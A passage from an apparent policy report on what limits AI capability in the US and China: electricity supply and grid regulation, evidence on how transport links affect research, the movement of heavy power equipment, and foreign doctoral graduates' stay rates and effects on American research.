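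Location further reduces the amount of usable electricity. China's best wind and sunshine are in the north and west, far from the eastern cities. When the long transmission lines between them are full, grid operators switch off wind and solar farms. Companies can build data centres closer to the power, which Beijing has encouraged since 2022 through its "East Data, West Compute" programme. Distant sites suit AI training because no user is waiting for an instant answer.

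A grid also needs spare plants it can call on when demand peaks, often on a hot evening as the sun goes down. China's peak demand passed 1,500 GW in July 2025, about the size of its whole fleet of coal and gas plants. That fleet grew by 6% in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). The increase, around 85 GW, was more than the United States added from all sources that year. Of the 86 GW that American developers plan to add in 2026, only 6.3 GW is gas, and most of the rest is solar and batteries. Actual additions can also fall short of plans, as in 2025, when the country added 10 GW less than the 63 GW the EIA expected.

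### Whether cheap power has given China better models

Abundant power has not put Chinese models ahead, most likely because American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters and China about 15%, though its data covered only a fraction of the total.

A low electricity price does little to reduce the cost of AI computing, because electricity is a small part of that cost. An advanced AI data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, mostly for chips, which companies expect to use for about five years. Spread over five years, that is $8 billion to $10 billion a year. At eight cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays, a year's electricity for each gigawatt costs $700 million, or about 7% of the total annual cost. Halving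 the electricity price would cut the cost of computing by less than 4%.

Having enough electricity matters far more than having it cheap, and China has an advantage in supply. Chinese companies can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis found that a large Huawei system could do more calculations than Nvidia's best rack at the time but used nearly four times as much power, or more than twice as much per calculation. China has enough electricity to run such systems, and some provinces have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. China's power advantage would grow if its factories could make enough chips to use the electricity.

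### Who pays for the power

Some companies build their own power plants. American developers have proposed 47 GW of gas plants on data-centre sites, according to Kauf, and satellite images show land clearing or construction at about a fifth of the projects. A site that isn't connected to the grid has no outside supply when a generator fails, so the IEA calculates that developers need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses. The 47 GW could therefore supply only 28 to 36 GW of demand. The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas at data centres worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. It doubts that building on site is always quicker than connecting to the grid, because turbines are scarce. Elon Musk's xAI, however, says it built its first Memphis data centre in 122 days in 2024, partly by bringing in portable gas turbines. People living nearby complained about the pollution.

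With on-site plants, the AI company pays most of the cost. With a grid connection, it shares the network with other customers and can raise or lower their bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 TWh, which works out to five cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 5 TWh and the utility has nothing to build, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to four cents. If the utility has to spend an extra $400 million a year on lines and plants, it rises to 5.6 cents. If the data centre then uses only half the power it reserved, it rises to 6.2 cents, and other customers cover the gap. A minimum payment like Ohio's protects them in that last case.

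The IEA reaches the same general conclusion, that data centres can lower prices where a grid has power to spare and raise them where it doesn't. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, covering 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and Washington, DC, has little to spare. It holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available at peak times. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day to $270 in the auction for the year that began in June 2025. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had raised the total bill by $9.3 billion, part of which households paid.

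The federal government mostly lends. In October 2025 the energy department guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to a subsidiary of American Electric Power, AEP Ohio's parent company, to rebuild about 5,000 miles of lines in five states. A month later the department lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company that is restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and has agreed to sell the output to Microsoft for 20 years. Borrowers must repay these loans, so the subsidy is the lower interest rate plus the risk taxpayers bear if a project fails. If the rate is two points lower, a $1 billion loan saves the borrower about $20 million a year, which helps but seldom decides whether a company builds.

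The strongest American example of public investment in power is in Texas, where electricity customers paid for it. In 2008 state regulators chose zones in the windy west and ordered about 3,600 miles of new lines to the eastern cities, before developers had committed to all the wind farms that would use them. Utilities finished the lines by early 2014 for about $7 billion and spread the cost over bills across most of the state. Texas now leads in new supply, and developers plan to put 40% of the country's new solar capacity and 53% of its new batteries there in 2026, according to the EIA. Texas had advantages that most states lack, such as a grid almost entirely inside its borders, so one set of regulators could approve the routes and divide the cost.

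China uses the same approach on a much larger scale. In January 2026 the state-owned company State Grid announced that it would invest 4 trillion yuan, about $570 billion, by 2030. Chinese customers ultimately pay for much of this too, but planners decide where the lines go, and counties cannot vote on the routes.

### Federal rules and local votes

American states have traditionally decided how large users connect to the grid, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees long-distance transmission and the wholesale market. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to write national rules for large users. Instead, on 18 June 2026 it ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to defend their rules or change them. The orders, according to FERC, cover five subjects:

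- faster studies
- preventing large users from shifting costs to others
- data centres that share a site with a power plant
- new kinds of service for users who can cut back on request
- joint studies of large users and the power plants near them

White & Case, a law firm, notes that the orders apply to users with a peak demand above 50 MW. The orders did not themselves change any rule, according to *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, a summary by another law firm, Foley & Lardner. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules on Data Centers* that FERC did less than the administration wanted. The orders leave out most of Texas, whose grid is largely outside FERC's authority, and the parts of the South and West that have no regional grid operator.

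The details have been hard to settle in PJM. In July, PJM (2026) told FERC that it wanted to connect every large user, but that those without enough supply of their own might have to cut back before anyone else. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On 16 November, all the grid operators filed new proposals. PJM now wants to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

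A faster review will help only if developers then build the plants. PJM reopened its queue to new power plants in 2026 and received applications for 811 projects totalling 220 GW, according to ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds*. Across the country, developers built only about 13% of the capacity that entered such queues between 2000 and 2019. At that rate, PJM would gain about 29 GW, but it expects demand to grow by 30 GW by 2030, mainly because of data centres. Some old plants will also close in the meantime. PJM has since raised the deposits that developers must pay, which should discourage the weakest projects.

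Local opposition has also grown. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that on 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, voters in 10 states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures to restrict their construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

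Forty-one places are few in a country with about 3,100 counties, and a developer rejected by one town can try another, but good alternatives are limited because developers want sites near cities, with spare grid capacity and fibre-optic cable. Opponents were already having an effect before the votes. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted 20 projects worth $98 billion that opponents had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 alone, though some have probably gone ahead later or elsewhere. The worked example above suggests that part of the opposition is a dispute over bills, which regulators could settle by making data centres pay for the capacity they reserve. That would not address objections to noise, water use or nearby turbines.

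### Power compared with chips, money and permits

Electricity is not the only thing holding AI back. High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, ran short in late 2025, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Analysts estimate that until then, factories can make enough for about 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide. The largest technology companies planned about $715 billion of capital spending in 2026, which would buy 14 to 18 GW if they spent it all on AI data centres. Smith and colleagues' forecast requires about 17 GW of new American grid connections a year.

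The three figures measure slightly different things, but they are close, as one would expect. Companies match their chip orders, funding and power reservations to one another, so no single shortage stays much worse than the others for long. Extra power in 2027 would therefore speed AI up only a little unless memory makers also produced more. Nadella's idle chips are consistent with this, because a company can run out of power at one site while the industry as a whole is short of memory.

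Over a whole year the United States isn't short of energy for data centres either. To reach 649 TWh in 2030, their use would have to grow by about 76 TWh a year, almost exactly what the wind and solar farms added in 2025 will produce annually. The difficulty is supplying data centres at peak times and in the right places. In 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new users cut their yearly electricity use by an average of 0.25%, mostly in the hours of highest demand. That is about half the connections in the Berkeley forecast. The Duke estimate ignores bottlenecks on individual lines, so the true figure is lower, but even a third of it would cover more than a year's growth. Cutting back costs data centres little, since they can pause training or use batteries for a few hours, and it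 costs taxpayers almost nothing. FERC's order on flexible users could therefore do more by 2028 than any loan the government makes now.

Permits delay transmission lines more than construction does. Developers proposed SunZia, a 550-mile line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006. They started building it in 2023 and finished in about three years. Faster federal approval would have saved some of the 17 years before construction, but several of the obstacles were disputes over the route with landowners, tribes and a military testing range, which money would not have settled.

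American companies can also build abroad. OpenAI and its partners have begun a campus in Abu Dhabi that they say will eventually reach 5 GW. A shortage of power at home may therefore move data centres out of the country without slowing the companies' model development much. Whether that counts as a loss of American AI capability depends on how capability is defined, since the models would still be American but the chips would be in territory controlled by another government.

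Power may become the tightest limit on AI after 2027, when new memory factories open. Public investment in transmission could arrive in time only if it began soon, because the Texas lines took nearly six years from the regulators' decision. Infrastructure has a much lower estimated return per dollar than research, but it has an advantage for a government unsure about AI, because homes, factories and electric cars can use the lines if demand from data centres falls short. A gas plant built on one company's site may be of little use to anyone else.

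## What roads, railways and flights do for research

Transport could affect a country's AI capability by bringing researchers together and by getting heavy equipment and workers to where companies build data centres and power plants. Economists have studied the effect on researchers closely, usually by counting patents and papers. None of the main studies isolates AI, though, and the closest one covers China's electronics industry.

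### Highways and patents

Governments build roads both in booming places and in struggling places that need the jobs, so comparing regions with many and few roads doesn't show what effect the roads have. Agrawal, Galasso and Oettl (2017), in *Roads and Innovation*, avoided this problem by using old maps to predict how much interstate highway each of 220 American metropolitan areas would have. The maps showed the 1947 plan for the network, the railways of about 1898 and the routes explorers took between 1528 and 1850. Those routes predict modern roads because easy ground suits horses, trains and cars, but they probably had little other influence on invention in the 1980s.

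Among regions that started with the same number of patents, one with 10% more highway in 1983 produced 1.7% more patents five years later. Companies would have had to spend about 3.4% more on research to get the same increase. Roads seem to help partly by letting inventors draw on work done further away in the same region. In regions with many highways, the local patents that inventors cited came from 46 km away on average, compared with 24 km elsewhere. The gain was larger in fast-moving fields, which suggests that AI might benefit more than most fields. But it was smaller for large companies, which do most of the leading work in AI.

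The value of this research is small compared with the cost of a road. The economists roughly estimate that another 100 km of highway in Los Angeles would have increased patenting as much as a $44 million research subsidy. The Century Freeway, which opened there in 1993, cost about $2.2 billion for 17 miles, or about $8 billion per 100 km. That freeway was unusually expensive, but the gap is wide enough that research can only be a side benefit of a road people want for other reasons.

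*Roads to innovation* (Bottasso, 2022) used the Roman road network in a similar way for Italy and found a larger effect, with 10% more highway producing 3% to 4% more patents. Joining a network for the first time may matter more than adding to one. *Making a Market* (Andersson, Berger and Prawitz, 2023) found that patenting in Swedish municipalities rose sharply once they had a railway connection between 1830 and 1910, largely because new inventors appeared. The United States finished most of its highway network decades ago, so it has less to gain from building more highways.

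### Cheaper flights and direct flights

The American low-cost airline Southwest created a natural experiment by starting new routes at different times. In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020) followed 758 pairs of university chemists who worked at least 200 miles apart and wrote at least one paper together. Fares fell by about 17% when Southwest arrived, and the pairs it connected then published about two-thirds more joint papers (margin of error 30% to 110%). The average pair wrote one joint paper every nine years, so the gain was roughly one extra paper per pair every 14 years.

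The fares probably caused the increase, because collaboration was not rising before Southwest arrived and did not rise on routes it abandoned within two years. Joint papers between American regions also rose by 64% in biology and by 15% to 27% in chemistry, physics and engineering. Mathematicians, who like many AI researchers need little laboratory equipment, wrote 28% more papers with distant partners, though that result is only just statistically significant. The economists did not report a figure for computer science.

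Shorter journeys may matter to a leading AI company, even though cheaper tickets mean little to it. *Innovation on Wings* compares pairs of cities just under and just over 6,000 miles apart, using flights from 5,015 airports between 2005 and 2015. Rules on crew rest make the longer flights much more expensive to run, so airlines offer fewer of them. A 10% increase in nonstop flights between two places led to 3.4% more citations between their patents and 1.4% more joint patents. Companies gained over three times as much as academic institutions. Citations between innovation hubs rose by 5.2%, while other routes gained almost nothing. If AI follows this pattern, direct flights help it mainly when they connect research hubs such as San Francisco and London.

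Simple correlations are much harder to interpret. *The impact of air transport availability on research collaboration* (2018) found that four universities published more with researchers in places that had good air links, but it could not establish whether the flights led to the collaboration or the other way round.

### High-speed rail in China

China's high-speed trains roughly doubled the speed of rail travel between its main university cities and smaller ones nearby. Dong, Zheng and Kahn (2018), in *The Role of Transportation Speed in Facilitating High Skilled Teamwork*, measured the effect on research using about 1.5 million journal papers from 2001 to 2016. After a city joined the network, its researchers published about 10% more papers. Pairs of connected cities produced 11% more joint papers. Smaller cities within an hour and a half of a major university city gained most, and those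 more than three hours away had no measurable gain. A link between two major university cities made little difference, probably because researchers could already travel easily between them.

These estimates are less secure than those for American roads and flights. The Chinese government chose which cities to connect, so the economists tried to predict its choices from old railway lines and the positions of military bases. But they then multiplied the predictions by the date when each city joined, so the calculation still depended on the government's timing. Connected cities had shown no similar growth in joint papers between 2001 and 2005, before the trains, which supports the estimates. The data also leave out most AI research because it is published at conferences. In science and technology, the gain in papers weighted by journal quality was too small to distinguish from chance.

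*Agglomeration spillover, Accessibility by High-Speed Rail, and Urban Innovation in China* (Hou, 2022) is the study closest to computing. It covers the electronic information industry, which has recently accounted for a quarter to a third of China's invention patents. Cities of one to three million people produced more innovation when trains gave them access to universities, skilled workers, suppliers and customers elsewhere, but this link appeared only when Hou counted places more than about two hours away. Cities with their own leading science and engineering universities also produced more innovation, regardless of their rail connections.

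Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Why high-speed rail causes heterogeneous spatial patterns in firm innovation*, studied patent applications by county. In high-tech services, more companies began to patent after high-speed rail arrived, but individual companies did not patent significantly more.

Most of China's leading AI companies are in cities with far more than three million people, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, so these studies suggest that the trains helped them little. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, may be an exception, because it has over ten million people but only one of China's 39 top universities, and Shanghai is about an hour away by train. But Alibaba had made Hangzhou a centre of the internet industry before the fast line opened in 2010.

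### New research and research that moved

A better-connected city may draw its new researchers from other cities, which adds nothing to the national total. The main studies check for this in different ways.

| Study | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Effect of highways in surrounding regions | No clear loss, but 10% more highway nearby could mean anything from 8% fewer patents to 3% more |
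| Agrawal and colleagues | Inventors who stayed in the same place | Patents building on local work rose 0.6%, against 1.8% for all inventors |
| Catalini and colleagues | Papers with colleagues at home | Up 10% overall, but the most productive pairs wrote half as many with less productive colleagues |
| Dong and colleagues | Researchers who did not change city | Papers rose about 15%, more than for all researchers |
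| Zheng and colleagues | City centres and outlying counties | A gain overall, though outlying counties lost skilled people to the cities |

The best evidence that transport links lead to new research, rather than just relocating it, is higher output from people who didn't move. Both the American highways and the Chinese trains raised the output of people who stayed, although newcomers and new inventors account for much of the American effect. This evidence doesn't cover the places that people left. Dong and colleagues also tracked researchers who moved, and found that a fast train to a major university city made a smaller city as attractive to them as an 80% larger population would have. Some of the papers that the connected cities gained would therefore have appeared elsewhere.

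In the flights study, new routes led to about 300 extra joint papers a year between American regions in chemistry and related fields, but some of these replaced papers that the same scientists would have written with local colleagues. Papers by distant collaborators receive about 7% more citations in chemistry and over 20% more in mathematics, so the switch was probably worthwhile.

Transport also changes where companies put their research. MIT News' *Fewer layovers, better-connected airports, more firm growth* reports that multinational companies, especially in knowledge industries, tend to open subsidiaries in cities they can reach by direct flight. *The construction of high-speed railway and urban innovation capacity* (2022) attributes only 2% to 12% of the innovation gain in China's less developed cities to additional joint research. The rest must have come in other ways, perhaps including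 companies finding new customers or opening new sites. *Trains of thought* reports that connected cities also shifted towards the technologies of the cities they were connected to. This suggests that ideas spread between them, which could help a country use AI more widely without improving its best models.

### AI work clusters in a few cities

Despite cheap flights and video calls, AI remains one of the most geographically concentrated industries. In 2021 Mark Muro and Sifan Liu of Brookings found that the San Francisco and San Jose areas accounted for about a quarter of America's AI conference papers, patents and companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are within about 40 miles.

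The economist Enrico Moretti found that about 70% of American inventors in computer science were in ten cities. Inventors who moved to a larger cluster in their own field then produced more and better patents. He calculated that spreading inventors evenly across the country would reduce the number of American patents by about 11%. A railway could therefore do some harm if it led researchers to leave San Francisco for a cheaper city, but it could help if it let people elsewhere visit San Francisco more often. For American AI, the roads and commuter trains around San Francisco Bay may well matter more than any railway between cities.

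Remote work does not seem to have replaced meeting in person. Catalini and colleagues cite a study in which Bitnet, an early computer network for universities, increased collaboration between pairs of universities by 40%. In another study, moving laboratories close together on a Paris campus raised their chance of collaborating by 3.5 times. Highways continued to increase patenting as the internet spread, though by less. In 2023 Yiling Lin, Carl Frey and Lingfei Wu examined 20 million papers and 4 million patents and found that teams spread across different places were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in the same place. Teams choose how to work, so part of that difference may come from the kinds of project people do remotely.

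AI research has benefited from both meeting in person and working remotely. Noam Shazeer joined the Google group that invented the transformer after overhearing some of its members talking in a corridor, according to *Wired*. More than a thousand volunteers in dozens of countries worked mostly online in 2021 and 2022 to build BLOOM, a large open language model. BLOOM was never close to the frontier, but the project had far less money than the companies that were.

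This evidence supports only modest conclusions about AI. Better transport links probably add some joint research between places that already have strong researchers, and they help middle-sized cities more than the leading ones. They don't help a researcher who can't get a visa. *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (2025) proposes that visa policy and transport links work together, because visa-free entry to China attracts more passengers and gives airlines a reason to add direct flights.

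### Moving transformers, turbines and workers

The chips themselves are easy to move. One of Nvidia's 2025 racks holds 72 chips, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kW. A 1 GW data centre has enough power for roughly 7,000 of these racks after allowing for cooling. Together they weigh about 10,000 tonnes, which a large cargo plane could carry in about a hundred flights.

Power equipment is harder to move. The US energy department reported in 2014 that a large transformer weighs between 100 and 400 tons. Trucks on interstate highways may normally weigh no more than 40 tons, so a haulier needs special permits from every state on the route and has to check that each bridge can bear the load. Railways can carry the heaviest units on Schnabel cars, which hold the transformer between two halves of the wagon, but the department counted only about 30 of these in North America. Moving and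 installing a transformer, with related expenses, typically added 25% to 30% to its factory price. Most large transformers in the United States come from abroad, so the journey usually starts at a port. Utilities can order three smaller units instead of one large one, which are easier to move but cost more.

Large gas turbines weigh as much as the heaviest transformers. In 2007 Siemens sent a 444-tonne turbine from its Berlin factory to a power station in Bavaria, mostly by barge. It could generate about 340 MW, so a 1 GW site would need three like it. Portable turbines like those xAI used in Memphis avoid this transport problem, though they usually burn more gas for the same electricity.

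Workers also have to reach the site. Roughly 6,000 people were working on construction in 2025 at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, a city of about 130,000. Projects of that size fill local roads and housing, and they compete with one another for electricians.

Developers wait two to three years for a factory to build a transformer, while delivery takes weeks, or a few months on a difficult route. Better roads and railways would therefore let a data centre open only slightly sooner. They have more influence on where companies build, since a developer can rule out a site with weak bridges and no railway or port nearby. Countries with poor transport may lose projects, but the United States and China have plenty of sites that heavy equipment can reach.

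## Whether foreign students stay, and what they add

Foreign students on temporary visas earned 58% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, while citizens and permanent residents earned 37%, according to ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* (2025). The foreign share was 51% in 2012, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), and Chinese and Indian students account for a little over half of the foreign total.

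Some sources give higher figures, such as the 64% that Rafael Reif quoted. Differences in how sources handle missing data can explain a gap of that size. In 2025 the Computing Research Association counted 962 foreigners among 1,909 new computer science PhDs. That is 50% of all graduates, but 64% of those whose residence status their departments knew.

The value of these graduates to American AI depends on whether they stay and whether their work adds to what Americans would have done anyway.

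### Where leading AI researchers come from

The NeurIPS conference accepts about a quarter of submitted papers, so think tanks treat its authors as a sample of the field's leading researchers. MacroPolo, which belonged to the Paulson Institute in Chicago and closed in 2025, compared the 2019 and 2022 authors in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). It used the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin, so someone who grew up in China and went to college in Boston counts as American. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) applied the same method to more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference, and The Economist applied it to almost 4,000.

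| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 (Carnegie) | 2025 (The Economist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 57% | about 50% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 34% | 32% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 41% | 37% |
| Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% | 68% |

The estimates vary by several points. Carnegie's 2026 study, for example, puts the American share of 2022 authors at 46% rather than 42%. But every version shows that share falling. The share of authors with an American first degree also fell, from 20% in 2019 to 12% or 13% in 2025.

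A web page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, presented as version 3.0 of MacroPolo's study, puts the share of Chinese-educated researchers working in China at only 11%. The page is not a reliable source, because MacroPolo announced when it closed that it would publish nothing more on its site, and both 2025 studies found a figure about six times as high.

In 2019 about 27% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, which works out to 16% of all authors. By 2025 their share of all authors had fallen to about 11%, but NeurIPS had grown from 1,428 papers to 5,823. The number of Chinese-educated authors working in the United States therefore nearly tripled, even if papers had no more authors than before. The number working in China grew much faster.

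NeurIPS is also becoming a poorer guide to who builds frontier models. The Economist notes that Chinese academics need conference papers to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work for companies that publish little. The limited evidence from those companies also shows that they depend heavily on immigrants. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta named as joining its "superintelligence" laboratory when it was set up in 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China. Of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including designers and marketing staff, 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution.

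### How many graduates stay

NSF's statistics office, NCSES, surveys people who earned American doctorates and estimates how many of the foreign graduates still live in the United States. The table combines its estimates for 2023, from *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), with those for 2021, from the previous round (NCSES 2024).

| Group | Still there after about 5 years, 2021 | 2023 | Still there after about 10 years, 2021 | 2023 |
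|---|---|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 71% | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| Computing and mathematics | 79% | 75% | 63% | 76% |
| Engineering | 73% | 80% | 72% | 71% |
| Social sciences | 53% | 49% | 41% | 49% |
| From China | 88% | 83% | 81% | 85% |
| From India | 79% | 86% | 77% | 75% |
| From South Korea | 57% | 50% | 43% | 45% |

Most foreign students who earn doctorates in computing stay, including most of the Chinese and Indian students who earn many of these degrees. The figures are too noisy to show much more. The ten-year stay rate for computing and mathematics rose from 63% to 76% between two surveys whose graduate cohorts overlap by a year, a jump that changes in the job market could not plausibly explain. The survey covers only about a tenth of past graduates, and those who have gone abroad are less likely to answer.

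It is also hard to tell whether Chinese graduates are becoming more likely to leave. An older federal series, based on different data, put their five-year stay rate at 92% for people who graduated around 2000, so the 83% may be part of a slow decline. Graduates' stated plans show no such decline. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay* (2025) reports that 79% of new Chinese doctorate recipients planned to stay in 2018, 74% in 2021 and 79% in 2024. All of them answered before the restrictions of 2025.

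Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, matched American science and engineering dissertations from 1980 to 2019 with the graduates' later papers. They used the addresses on those papers, rather than surveys, to see where people worked. About 10% of graduates had left the country after five years and 25% after 15. Among those whose dissertations concerned AI, between 20% and 30% had left after 15 years.

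Those percentages include American graduates, who seldom leave. Foreigners made up a little over 40% of the total, so if nearly all the leavers were foreign, more than half of foreign graduates had left within 15 years. That implies a much lower stay rate than the federal figure. It is probably too low for AI, because the method follows only people who keep publishing and so misses graduates who join American companies and stop writing papers.

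Shvadron and colleagues also counted patent citations to see who uses the work of scientists who leave the United States. American patent owners made about 70% of the world's patent citations to work these scientists had published before leaving, and about 50% of those to work they published afterwards. The new home country's share rose from 2% to 10%. So the United States loses something when a scientist leaves, but it still uses the science more than the new country does. Patents are a weak measure for AI, however, because companies protect much of their AI work through secrecy.

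Most of the people who leave do not go to China. About half of recent emigrants in the study went to Asia, and of those who went to East or South Asia, 40% went to China. The Computing Research Association's figures show the same pattern among people who earned computing doctorates at American universities in 2025. Of the 1,472 whose first workplace was known, 104 had gone abroad, 23 of them to China. Departments had lost track of another 621, who are probably more likely than the others to be overseas.

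Immigration policy affects the rate at which foreign graduates stay. Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie estimated in 2020 that each year of delay in getting a green card lowered Chinese graduates' stay rate by 2.4 percentage points. Indian graduates who faced a wait of at least five and a half years had a stay rate about 9 points lower.

### The 100 Chinese researchers of 2019

MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 people with undergraduate degrees from Chinese institutions who were studying or working at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked them up six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere. Of those 87 people, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing their training.

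That is a loss of about 2% a year, over a period that included the China Initiative, the pandemic and the ban on some Chinese graduate students. It is the best evidence that hostile politics did not drive established researchers away.

The sample has only 100 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Everyone in it had reached the United States and published at a leading conference by 2019, so the sample leaves out people who had gone home earlier or never came. Many had probably secured green cards or good jobs before the worst tensions. The follow-up ended in 2025, too early to capture much effect from that year's policies.

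In The Economist's sample, by contrast, more graduates were returning to China. Among Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, 12% were working in China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. The two findings are compatible, because the 2025 authors include recent graduates who went straight home and people trained in countries other than the United States. The sample probably overstates the share of all graduates who return, because those who go to Chinese universities keep publishing at NeurIPS, while those who join companies such as OpenAI may not.

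Counting how many people stay also gives each person equal weight. The ten who returned to China include two heads of start-ups, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. One of the ten is Zhilin Yang, the founder of Moonshot. If a few people account for most of the progress in AI, the effect of losing ten people out of 100 could be very large or very small, depending on who leaves.

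### Evidence that newcomers add to research

A foreign researcher who stays adds to a country's AI capability only if the job would otherwise have gone to someone less able, or to nobody. Economists have tested this with several historical shocks.

Jennifer Hunt and Marjolaine Gauthier-Loiselle found in 2010 that immigrant college graduates patent at twice the rate of American-born ones, because far more of them have science and engineering degrees. From this difference alone, raising immigrant graduates' share of the population by one percentage point should raise patents per head by about 6%. The actual increase could be smaller if immigrants took the places of American inventors, or larger if they helped them. To measure it, Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle compared American states between 1940 and 2000. They predicted which states would gain the most immigrants from where immigrants lived in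 1940, since immigrants tend to settle near earlier arrivals from the same region. A one-point rise increased patents by 9% to 18%, more than the newcomers' own patents would explain. The weakness of this method is that the places that attracted immigrants in 1940, such as New York and California, may have had other lasting advantages.

Eric Stuen, Ahmed Mobarak and Keith Maskus studied foreign doctoral students in 2,300 American science and engineering departments from 1973 to 1998. They used economic shocks and policy changes in the students' home countries to identify changes in enrolment unrelated to the departments' own prospects. More doctoral students led to more publications and citations, and foreign and American students contributed about equally. A department's research output would therefore stay about the same if an equally good American took a foreign student's place, but if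 the place stayed empty, the department would lose about as much as if it had lost an American.

The strongest results come from studies of scientists whom governments drove out. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. They found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' specialities, compared with the specialities of other German chemists. The gain came mainly from new people entering those fields, not from established inventors becoming more productive.

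Moser and Shmuel San studied the quotas of the 1920s that kept out eastern and southern Europeans. After the quotas, American scientists produced about two-thirds fewer additional patents in the fields where eastern and southern European scientists had worked than in other fields. This is one of the few studies of restricting immigration rather than of immigrants arriving, which makes it one of the most relevant to current policy. But science was much smaller then, and a few people could determine whether a field succeeded.

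### Evidence that they displace others

George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the mathematicians who emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, over 300 of whom settled in the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed separately and was very strong in some areas, so American mathematicians in those areas suddenly had many more competitors. These Americans published less than colleagues in other areas, moved to lower-ranked universities more often, and were less likely to write a highly cited paper. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the lost output, so the total number of papers produced in the United States hardly changed.

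Doran also studied H-1B visas with Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen, comparing companies that won and lost the lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007. This is close to a true experiment because chance alone separated the two groups. An extra visa had no detectable effect on a company's patents over the next eight years. In most of their estimates, it increased the company's total employment by much less than one person, so the visa holder largely took the place of someone else the company would have hired. They also found some evidence of lower average pay and higher profits. This study is the best evidence for the view that the visas mostly benefit employers.

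Wages in computing show a similar but milder effect. John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales built a model of the American economy during the 1990s technology boom. They estimated that without immigration in that period, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6% to 5.1% more in 2001, and 6% to 11% more Americans would have worked in the field. But the technology industry would have been smaller and its products more expensive. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and programmers in 2001 did not compete for the same jobs as people with doctorates in machine learning.

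In 2007, Borjas found no sign that foreign students displaced the typical American from graduate school. But he found that white American men lost places when foreign enrolment rose, especially at the most elite universities, which also train most leading AI researchers.

### Why the results differ

The lottery studies also disagree with one another. Doran, Gelber and Isen used lotteries that covered only the small group of applications that arrived on the day the visas ran out. In April 2007 employers filed so many applications at once that the government held a lottery for most of that year's visas. Parag Mahajan and four colleagues linked that lottery to census records and found that winning companies grew, were more likely to survive and did not, on balance, employ fewer American-born graduates. Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner found that start-ups that won more visas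 were more likely to raise money and go public, and produced more patents. Small companies that depend on a few specialists seem to gain a lot from a visa, while large employers can often hire somebody else.

A comparison between companies also can't show the effect on the country. If a company loses the lottery and the engineer joins a competitor, the company loses a worker but the United States loses nothing. If the engineer leaves the country, the loss is larger than one company's records show. Britta Glennon found that when the H-1B limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, American multinationals responded by hiring abroad, mainly in China, India and Canada. They hired about 0.4 people overseas for every visa the government refused, and the most international companies hired about 0.9. For those companies, the restriction moved jobs abroad and did little to open them to Americans.

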